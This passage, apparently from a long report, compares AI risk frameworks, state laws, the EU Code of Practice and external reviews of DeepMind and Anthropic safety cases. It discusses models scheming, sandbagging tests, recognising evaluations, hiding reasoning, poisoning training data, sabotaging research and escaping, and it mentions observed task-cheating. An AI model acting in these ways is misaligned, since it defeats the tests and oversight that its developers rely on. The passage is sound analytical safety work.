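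The Code also lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other features of a model or its surroundings. Some are less dramatic, such as unreliable performance and poor coordination between AI systems. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of the non-profit SaferAI called these lists the best he had seen. They should help a signatory notice pathways it would otherwise miss. But the experiment with the car that won't start suggests that people who work through the lists will give too little thought to anything not listed. Signatories must also carry out open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour and could reveal a pathway the lists omit.

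Most of the Code's language about depth is flexible. For example, signatories choose an "appropriate" number of scenarios with an appropriate level of detail. Evaluation teams also need enough time to do competent work, and here the Code is more definite, treating at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This is close to a minimum number of hours per risk. It can't guarantee a good analysis, but a developer would find it hard to defend one done in an afternoon.

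Signatories also have to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for weak testing and for how accurate similar assessments have been. This puts into practice Ord and colleagues' advice to consider the chance that an analysis is wrong, although the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

### When the Code allows less analysis

A signatory can skip the independent outside evaluation it would normally have to arrange for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use this exemption, the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, and the new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The signatory must also know of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

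This seems sensible when the new model is a smaller, cheaper version of one that someone has analysed thoroughly. But the earlier model can also be one that reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025, provided the signatory knows it well and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. That model need not have gone through the Code's full process. If its developer overlooked a pathway, the signatory could easily miss it in the new model too, because it would see no difference between them. This loophole matters less at the frontier, since a much more capable model wouldn't qualify.

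Small companies may also put less detail in their reports, and a signatory needn't protect a model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable one, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

In April 2025, while experts were still writing the Code, Fortune (2025) reported that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft that made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code requires signatories to analyse harmful manipulation. Other risks to democratic processes remain among the examples that signatories consider in their own search for other risks.

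### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

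The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across many separate incidents. Suppose bad medical advice from a chatbot contributed to 20 deaths a week in different places. About 1,000 people would die in a year, but no incident would come near 50 deaths, and bad medical advice isn't on the list of causes. A developer could leave this pathway out of its framework and still comply with SB 53.

Developers also choose their own thresholds and methods, so the law can't ensure much depth of analysis even for the risks it covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. A developer can also reduce its risk of being fined by committing to less. The law's main effect may be to let outsiders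 see which risks a company has chosen to analyse.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, so it will probably do more to speed up incident reporting than to widen the range of risks developers study. Illinois legislators have taken up their own bill, SB 315.

### OpenAI's tracked categories

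Companies began writing such frameworks before any law required them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities by how much attention they get. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI sets thresholds and runs tests for three "tracked" categories, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A capability has to meet five criteria to get this treatment:

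1. Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. People couldn't already cause the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to put right.

The first two criteria depend on how much is known about the harm, and the third on its size. A neglected pathway is likely to fail the first two because nobody has traced its steps or designed a test for it. Under a similar rule at the chemical works, corrosion would have stayed off the list until someone bought an ultrasonic gauge to measure it. By contrast, ONR's exception to the graded approach calls for more rigour when the hazard is high and the risk is uncertain.

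In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked categories to a list of "research" categories. It explained that a working nuclear weapon requires fissile material, specialised equipment and classified expertise, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. The physical obstacles are a reason to think the risk is low, but the secrecy only explains why OpenAI can't measure it.

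The research list also includes acting for long periods without supervision, deliberately underperforming in tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promises to study these capabilities and develop ways to test them. Some already affect its other work. For example, once a model reaches a threshold in any tracked category, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against the model itself causing the harm.

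Within the tracked categories, the depth of analysis rises with the apparent risk. OpenAI first runs automated tests on each new frontier model. If the results leave doubt, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can ask for a "deep dive", which might include expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI says it will halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

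Even a tracked category can contain a thinly analysed pathway. OpenAI prioritises biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm, and it also uses the results as indicators for chemical weapons. This is a kind of bounding analysis, and it works if a model that can't help with biology can't help with chemistry either. The greater severity of biological weapons isn't evidence for that assumption, since a model could be weak in biology but still capable in chemistry.

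### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The three companies don't agree on which capabilities need thresholds. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares these versions of their frameworks with the EU Code:

| Company and version | Thresholds and tests | Watched or still exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy, underperforming in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, nuclear and radiological weapons |
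| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research | Reasoning that could help a model undermine human control |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | CBRN weapons, automated AI research | Cyberattacks |

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own list of risk categories. The threshold covers models that could cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. It is hard to see how the same risk could be measurable at one company and unsuitable for thresholds at another. The companies may have made different judgements under uncertainty, but if so, whether a category is listed is weak evidence of the size of the risk.

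Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* because it thought the capability wasn't yet well enough understood. That reason makes persuasion an almost exact example of a neglected pathway.

Version 3.0 replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's page about the policy, the company now relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. In a risk report, a developer argues how large the risks from its models are and why. This could link depth of analysis to risk more closely than a list of thresholds does, because the company has to defend its view of each risk. But a company can omit a failure pathway from a risk report as easily as from a list.

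### Orphan risks

OpenAI's handling of persuasion risk is unusually well documented. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Andrew Maynard, Future of Being Human, 2026) traces it through the company's published documents. In December 2023, persuasion was one of four tracked categories, with its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the measures that would replace it, including investigations of misuse and limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning.

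OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought back much of the same subject in May 2026 under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI wrote it to meet requirements in California and the EU, while the *Preparedness Framework* remained the company's main policy for the most serious risks. In the newer document, a severe harm can mean more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. That financial threshold is more than a hundred times lower than the one in the *Preparedness Framework*.

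Maynard calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential". Risks in this gap can become "orphan risks", which no one has clearly taken charge of. He draws on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026 to identify four filters that determine whether a risk stays in a company's own framework: whether it is measurable, how severe it is, whether it is auditable, and how much managing it would disadvantage the company against its competitors.

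Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation became much more likely between the two documents, and attributes its return in the second to the regulators. The EU Code probably had more influence than California's SB 53, because manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks but isn't in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

Harmful manipulation is back on the list, but OpenAI does not yet analyse it in as much depth as the other risks. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It estimates probability and severity for those three risks, and says its approach to manipulation is still at an early stage. The missing tiers are hard to reconcile with the Code, which lets signatories replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the compulsory four. However, OpenAI calls the document a public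 summary, so the AI Office may have seen more.

OpenAI also argues that monitoring after release often suits manipulation better than testing beforehand. This is partly convincing, because an influence campaign depends on fake accounts, audiences and months of repetition, which a laboratory test can't reproduce well. But researchers can measure some of the underlying ability in advance. Fortune mentions a Cornell and MIT study in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. The study also shows that persuasion isn't always harmful, which makes a threshold harder to set.

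An orphan risk isn't necessarily a neglected pathway. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was still studying persuasion and investigating misuse, and it may have analysed the subject in some depth. But it had withdrawn its public commitment to particular thresholds and responses, so outsiders could no longer check whether it had done enough.

Maynard's paper is a preprint. He revised it from a draft produced with Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which is one of the companies he examines. The companies' published criteria give some support to his first three filters. The fourth is harder to establish, because a company is unlikely to state in a safety framework that it dropped a risk to save money.

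### Scores for twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best company on each criterion |
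|---|---|---|
| Finding risks and modelling how they lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Risk modelling, which traces how a risk turns into harm, belongs to the area with the lowest median score. That area also covers the search for unknown risks, where most companies scored close to zero. They usually began with set categories, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, and described no process for noticing other risks.

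Every company also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. ONR gives its inspectors frequencies and doses to compare with an operator's estimates. Many of the AI frameworks instead use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition, so an outsider can't tell whether an analysis was deep enough to support the decision to release a model.

The scores should be read with some caution. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, so a careful company with a vague document would do badly. They checked whether a commitment was present but didn't judge its quality. They also work at SaferAI, and their criteria follow an earlier proposal by Campos, a co-author. Anthropic's score of 34% means it had promised about a third of what this group would like to see. The group says low scores may be natural in such a young field.

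*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) similarly reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. This is difficult partly because a model's abilities change with the instructions and tools people give it. The paper also warns that a topic with few listed open problems isn't necessarily in good shape, since researchers may not yet understand it well enough to say what the problems are.

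### Concentrating on catastrophes

Developers have a serious case for analysing only a short list of harms. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It also releases models more often than it used to, and a few expert testers can't study every possible harm before each release. With a long list, they could end up spending as much time on trivial errors as on biological weapons.

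Another reason, according to Stelling and colleagues, is that some AI harms might be irreversible or global. Aviation became safer partly because investigators learned from crashes, but a company whose model helps someone start a pandemic may not get a second attempt. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, users and doctors can report it and the company can correct the model. On this view, analysis before release should focus mainly on harms that nobody can safely learn from afterwards.

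Critics reply that AI is already hurting people. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that it focused on hypothetical future risks and ignored present harms, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power in a few companies. Their criticism applies fairly directly to a framework with a threshold of thousands of deaths, because most of these harms could never reach it.

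Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, while its bad medical advice kills 150 people every year. The attack causes fewer expected deaths, at 100 a year, but OpenAI's criteria would favour tracking the attack and leaving the advice to other parts of the company.

That doesn't settle where the testers should spend their next week. The estimate for the attack could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and only tests before release could safely improve it. The company might learn more about the advice by reading complaints and medical records for a week. But this argument for a short list assumes that someone reads those complaints and records. A slow harm spread over many countries may look like bad luck to each doctor who sees a case, much as damp insulation looked like a minor maintenance problem to the fitter.

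There is little good evidence on whether attention to catastrophes takes resources from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk didn't make people less concerned about immediate harms. This counts against crowding out in public opinion, but people can worry about two things at once more easily than a testing team can work on both. The companies could help answer this by publishing how many people and how much computing power they assign to each kind of risk.

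A short list would also be easier to defend if developers kept a public record of the risks they had left off it, with a reason for each and a date for reconsidering it. OpenAI already promises to review its research categories periodically. But when it removed persuasion from its list in 2025, it didn't move it to a research category, so that promise no longer covered the risk.

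## Which failure pathways published AI safety cases analyse, and what reviewers found missing

An AI developer's framework lists the risks it promises to analyse, but its safety cases and risk reports better show how far the analysis went. Outside reviewers have now examined several of these documents from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. For dangers from the model itself, both companies concentrate on a model that deliberately acts against its developer. They say much less about harm that begins with an ordinary mistake by a model or an employee.

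### DeepMind's two-branch argument

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's language models. They argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. An argument from inability has the advantage that nobody has to prove the model's aims are good, which is much harder. It has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
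2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supported the first branch with published research and its own threat modelling, and the second with tests on tasks that stand in for real scheming. If the first branch is right, the model only has to lack one of the abilities for the safety case to hold.

This gives the second branch some useful redundancy. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stealth tests gave the wrong answer and a 10% chance that the awareness tests did. If the errors are independent, the chance of both is only 1%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that severe harm doesn't need both abilities. The total doubt about the argument is then:

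0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.208

Halving the chance of error in both sets of tests would only reduce the total from 20.8% to 20.2%. The figures are invented, but with any similar figures the next hour of work should go to the first branch, which covers the ways a model could cause harm.

Errors in the two sets of test results may not be independent. If the model did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, both sets would be wrong for the same reason. DeepMind had noted this possibility, but its reviewers found no proof that ruled it out.

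### Four person-months of review

Stephen Barrett led the external review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. To counter confirmation bias, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends.

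The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. Their combined list contained many of the problems they developed over the following weeks, and the reviewers with the most relevant experience noticed the most. This fits the idea that reviewers achieve more in the first hours of an independent check than in later ones.

One premise of the first branch is that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred from this that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. The reviewers found only a short supporting paragraph, with no case studies or formal threat modelling, and offered two counter-examples.

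On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In each case, a bad change got past ordinary checks without any skill at hiding and reached a system that could do a great deal of damage.

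Knight Capital is the weaker example. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own thresholds, one of which was a loss above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of that. For CrowdStrike, Barrett and colleagues cite estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, although the title of their source gives £2.3 billion as an upper limit. Still, one good counter-example is enough to refute a claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm.

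Both cases were accidents, whereas a scheming model has to find an opportunity and avoid suspicion. But the model might only need its change to look like an honest error, which probably takes far less stealth than the most skilled humans are capable of. The examples therefore cast doubt on DeepMind's threshold, though they don't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have caused such an accident on purpose.

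### Severe harm without scheming

The reviewers also worked out four pathways of their own:

| Pathway | Must the model be misaligned? | Reviewers' view of its plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| A model weakens the company's safety systems, and a later model takes advantage | Yes | Low to moderate, but rising |
| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems | No | High without strong oversight |
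| A misaligned model causes harm directly | Yes | From low to medium-high, depending on the harm |
| An employee gives a model too much access or checks its work too little | No | Moderate |

Two of the reviewers' four scenarios don't require a misaligned model. In one, an engineer asks a coding assistant to change a cloud service. The change looks sensible, passes its automatic checks and is approved by a colleague, but normal variations in load later set off a failure that brings down systems hospitals and airlines use. In the other, a researcher tests a model in an environment that gives it wider access than the test needs.

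Stealth and situational awareness might make these outcomes worse, but the reviewers did not consider either necessary. The harm could therefore happen even if DeepMind's tests were entirely accurate. The review concludes that "mundane unreliability" could cause severe harm and advises developers to expect human error by default.

DeepMind researchers named mistakes as a category of risk in a separate paper in April 2025, along with harm from the interaction of many AI systems. The reviewers point out that the company's safety framework covers neither. Google presumably does a lot of work to keep its software reliable, and some of it may cover AI assistants. But the safety case doesn't refer to any such analysis, so readers can't tell whether anyone else has studied the pathway.

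The ratings in the table are also rough. The reviewers brainstormed pathways as a group, chose four to develop, and judged them without estimating frequencies. Their list is stronger evidence that the safety case was incomplete than of how dangerous each omission was.

Barrett's team advises future reviewers to draw up their own pathways before looking at the developer's. The experiment with the car that wouldn't start supports this. The team didn't quite follow this advice, since everyone had read DeepMind's safety case before the brainstorming began. A better test would give two teams the same description of the system, show only one of them the developer's list, and compare the pathways they found.

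### No analysis of criticality

ISO 26262, an international standard for cars, also takes a graded approach, based on the severity of a possible harm, people's exposure to the situation in which it could occur, and their ability to control it. Higher-risk combinations require more rigorous safety work.

The reviewers found no analysis of criticality in DeepMind's safety case, so they attempted one. They rated severity as high because DeepMind was concerned with severe harm. Controllability was uncertain because a scheming model would try to avoid detection. Exposure depended on whether DeepMind meant "internal deployment" to cover only DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services with billions of users.

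This ambiguity greatly affects how deep the analysis needs to be. A model that drafts emails for a research team can do limited damage. The same model could do far more if engineers let it change the settings of Google's cloud services, even though its stealth and situational awareness scores would be the same. The reviewers concluded that criticality was high. A comparable aircraft or car system would need a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment.

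DeepMind's tests also examined only the language model, which was one of 11 components in the reviewers' model of the whole system DeepMind would deploy. The other components included tools, memory, access rules and human reviewers. The tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use.

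The six reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that one of them, Bloomfield, helped develop. Their complaints about how DeepMind laid out its argument partly reflect how far it departed from that method. But the missing definitions of severe harm and internal deployment would be a problem under any method.

DeepMind had already noted at least nine of the defeaters in the review, such as how few people had attempted the tests for comparison, but said the safety case would still hold in the near future. It didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable, so acknowledging the defeaters did more to inform readers than to support the safety case.

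### Anthropic's 2025 pilot

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed how much risk already existed, without claiming that this risk met a level set in advance. It covered sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by a model that contribute to a later catastrophe, and focused on Claude Opus 4. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

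Bowman and colleagues based much of their argument on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. If true, these claims reduce the risk from many pathways at once, including some that nobody has listed. The researchers did not consider the claims sufficient, so they also analysed the most prominent pathways one by one.

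Anthropic's report analysed nine failure pathways, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. The pathways included sabotaging safety research, poisoning the data used to train later models, leaking information to harm the company, and influencing decisions in major governments. For each one, Anthropic listed the factors that reduced the risk and estimated how much they helped.

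METR agreed that the overall risk was low, but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It thought a model might conceal a simple aim without reasoning about it visibly, and that Anthropic had overstated how well its tests would work if the model recognised them as tests.

The first objection also applies to the individual pathways, because Anthropic's general claims ruled out complex sabotage and so cover a pathway only if it requires complex actions. METR found that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of two pathways, targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoning of training data. A general claim works like a bounding analysis, so someone still has to show that each pathway falls within the bound.

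Anthropic also revised parts of its report after METR asked for details about its claim that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out as it works. Such pressure can make the written reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

The review ran from 20 August to 28 October. An earlier draft raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version contains three significant issues and nine minor ones. The lists aren't exactly comparable because METR added some issues along the way, but Anthropic evidently fixed many. METR managed to interview only one Anthropic employee to check the company's answers.

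### Eight pathways for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic published a second sabotage report, for Claude Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the report dealt mainly with actions models take on their own, without malicious instructions from people. Anthropic again rated the risk as very low but not negligible.

The list now had eight pathways because it no longer had a separate entry for leaks intended to harm the developer. Anthropic also relied on four general claims. One was that its alignment assessment, a set of tests and other checks, had found no evidence of dangerous goals. Another was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.

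In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the overall rating but were uncertain about that last claim. They suspected the model could recognise artificial tests. They also knew of some minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed, such as cheating on tasks, which suggested it might have missed other things.

METR thought this weakened the analysis of three pathways: deliberately poor work across safety research, poisoned training data, and interference in government decisions. All three depend on the same assessment. Suppose it has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous tendency. Anthropic could study each pathway for another month without reducing that chance, whereas a better assessment would improve all three analyses. Counting eight separate pathway analyses can therefore overstate how much independent evidence there is.

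In 2025, Anthropic's analysis of sabotage at other AI companies explicitly assumed that no other major developer used a Claude model on a large scale with possibly weaker safeguards. The 2026 report no longer listed this among the claims that had to remain true. METR agreed that the pathway added little risk at the time, but wanted the assumption restored because the argument for low risk would be much weaker if another company began to use Claude heavily. Without the stated assumption, nobody would know when to reopen the analysis.

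METR's agreement depended partly on evidence from outside the report. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about harms that would appear quickly, but it provides little evidence about poisoned training data, which might have no effect until Anthropic had trained another model.

METR reviewed the report twice, because Anthropic revised it in response to the first review. METR (2026) recommends reading the first review, which covers the original version. That review is also more useful for studying neglected pathways, because the revised report does not show which gaps Anthropic had left before METR's feedback.

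### Research automation

Anthropic's broader Risk Report of February 2026 also covered the danger that AI could automate scientific research and speed up dangerous discoveries. The argument on this subject was thin and took up about five pages, compared with more than 50 for the sections before it.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, and that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. It therefore considered the risk very low in every field. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher at the company.

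METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found problems at each step of a survey of 16 employees. Employees who thought replacement within three months was unlikely could choose only one answer, "<50% chance". If all 16 had believed the chance was 40%, the survey would have looked just as reassuring. Anthropic asked the five employees who initially gave a more worrying answer to clarify what they meant, but did not contact those whose answers implied less risk. Four of the five then chose the lowest option, and one never directly answered the question. Anthropic had originally reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

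Anthropic assumed that AI research would serve as an early warning for other fields but didn't defend the assumption. METR thought it was probably correct but also wanted an argument for it. If a model became useful in some dangerous area of biology first, a survey of AI researchers wouldn't detect the change.

The most important gap concerned what might happen before full automation. METR gives the example of AI carrying out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still choose the direction. Suppose that work takes up 90% of a research project and choosing the direction takes up 10%. If AI made the 90% go 20 times faster, the project would take this fraction of its original time:

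0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 20 = 0.145

Research would then go almost seven times as fast, although the model couldn't fully replace a researcher. A shortage of computing power might reduce the gain. Even so, a test for full automation could keep producing reassuring results while the danger grew.

This resembles the American reactor studies that concentrated on the largest pipe break. Anthropic had analysed the most extreme version of the pathway, full automation, and treated its absence as enough to rule out the milder versions. But ruling out full automation doesn't rule out partial automation, which can arrive earlier and may be harder to notice.

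METR (2026) says it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a key field since its release.

Anthropic's August 2026 report did consider the speed of progress. According to the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), the company found that its models' capabilities were improving at an increasing rate, but less than twice as fast as before AI assistance. A doubling threshold can detect partial automation if someone can estimate how fast research would have gone without AI.

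### Honest mistakes in the August 2026 report

Anthropic published that report on 14 August and raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes its reasoning in detail. Anthropic kept the eight pathways and calculated the risk from each category of misalignment, in principle, as:

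risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

If the probability were 1%, the expected harm 1,000 deaths and the share of harm not prevented 10%, the risk would be 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 1 expected death. The categories distinguish misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations.

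Anthropic's definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes, so this sum leaves out any disaster, however likely, that begins with a well-meaning model writing bad code. Mowshowitz objects that a model can do serious harm incidentally, while pursuing another aim or through carelessness. He also finds it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its main threat models.

Anthropic claimed that its threat modelling was sufficient, meaning that the eight pathways it listed adequately represent the risk. Mowshowitz disagrees, comparing the pathways to test questions, which are a fair sample of a subject only if nobody prepared for those particular questions. Anthropic has spent at least a year preparing for most of these eight, so its safeguards may work better against them than against a pathway it hasn't thought of.

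METR had accepted a similar claim in its review of the Opus 4.6 report, that low risk across the eight pathways indicated low sabotage risk overall. The two views are partly compatible, because METR was judging deliberate sabotage by a less capable model, while Mowshowitz was also concerned with accidents and newer models.

Anthropic allowed for errors in its own analysis. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's arguments pointed to a very low risk, but the company rated the risk "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Ord and colleagues would probably approve of this adjustment. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had not used its power to request an external review.

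The same report showed that years of studying how a model might help someone make a biological weapon had not ensured that the safeguard was running. This is one of the risks that AI developers have studied most, and Anthropic has filters that block such help. The Next Web reports that the filters were not running on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026.

The published analyses compare as follows:

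| Pathway | Depth it received | Reviewers' finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro causes severe harm by scheming | Threat models and two sets of tests | Tests give weak evidence about real use |
| Staff misuse or over-rely on a well-behaved model at Google | Outside the safety case | Could cause severe harm without stealth |
| Opus 4.6 does poor safety research on purpose, poisons training data or influences governments | Individual analysis that relies on the alignment assessment | METR mostly agrees that the risk is low, but the assessment may miss dangerous tendencies |
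| Opus 4.6 sabotages particular safety projects, hides flaws in code, escapes, or runs without permission inside the company | Individual analysis | METR agrees and raises no significant issue specific to them |
| Opus 4.6 sabotages research at other AI developers | Individual analysis | METR agrees, but wants a missing assumption restored |
| Opus 4.6 automates research | A short section based mainly on a staff survey | Evidence inadequate, though METR agrees with the conclusion |
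| Anthropic's newer models make honest mistakes | Excluded from the misalignment analysis in August 2026 | Mowshowitz thinks incidental harm should be included |

The reviewers' tasks influenced what they found. METR mostly checked Anthropic's claims, so it was well placed to find weak evidence within a pathway. Barrett's team drew up its own pathways and found whole subjects missing. METR has also begun to make its own assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) independently examines the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, although this pathway was already on Anthropic's list.

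METR's independence was limited in the two 2026 reviews because Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing either one, although METR was free to tell people that a review was under way. Anthropic didn't use this power, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

### Are these criticisms fair to early documents?

DeepMind published its argument and Anthropic carried out its pilot voluntarily. Bowman and colleagues called their report practice for possible future obligations, and knew of no other frontier developer that had published a complete document of this kind. Barrett and colleagues say that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field, and that DeepMind was unusually open about its argument. A company that publishes nothing avoids this sort of criticism, so harsh reviews could discourage companies from publishing.

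The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. They applied the stricter standard for a deployment decision, which would be unfair if it was research. But DeepMind cited the safety case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document that describes the model to outsiders, so readers could reasonably have thought that it supported the decision to release the model.

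Rough estimates and untested methods are understandable in early safety cases, but an unclear scope is less excusable. DeepMind could have stated in one sentence that its argument didn't cover accidents. Anthropic was clearer about scope. Bowman and colleagues explained that they chose sabotage because its risks were new and could be hard to deal with without long preparation, whereas hallucination, in which a model makes things up, was a different kind of problem.

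That is a sensible reason to study sabotage first, but it doesn't show that honest mistakes pose little risk, and it becomes less persuasive as models get more access to important systems. The excuse that this work is at an early stage has also weakened. By August 2026 Anthropic had been working on these reports for about a year and was producing them regularly under its own policy, yet it still excluded honest mistakes from its misalignment analysis.

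Anthropic and Google may well analyse such mistakes elsewhere, for example in tests of model accuracy or software reliability. If so, they could cite that work and say how far it covers severe harm. Many accuracy tests measure how often a model is wrong, but not what happens when a single wrong answer reaches a payment system.

### Rebuilding on established safety assurance

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins and colleagues propose a more thorough change. They argue that people working on AI safety cases have borrowed the name from older industries without much of the method. AI developers typically build a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe to release because they found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, for instance against bird strikes, but their safety argument draws on decisions they have made since the design began.

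Under their proposal, a developer would identify hazards at the start and record each one in a hazard log, along with what has been done about it. The developer would first try to remove each hazard, then reduce the risk from those that remained, and finally name someone responsible for accepting the residual risk. This work would continue until the developer retired the model. Because the log covers training as well as release, a developer that found a problem early could still change how it builds the model.

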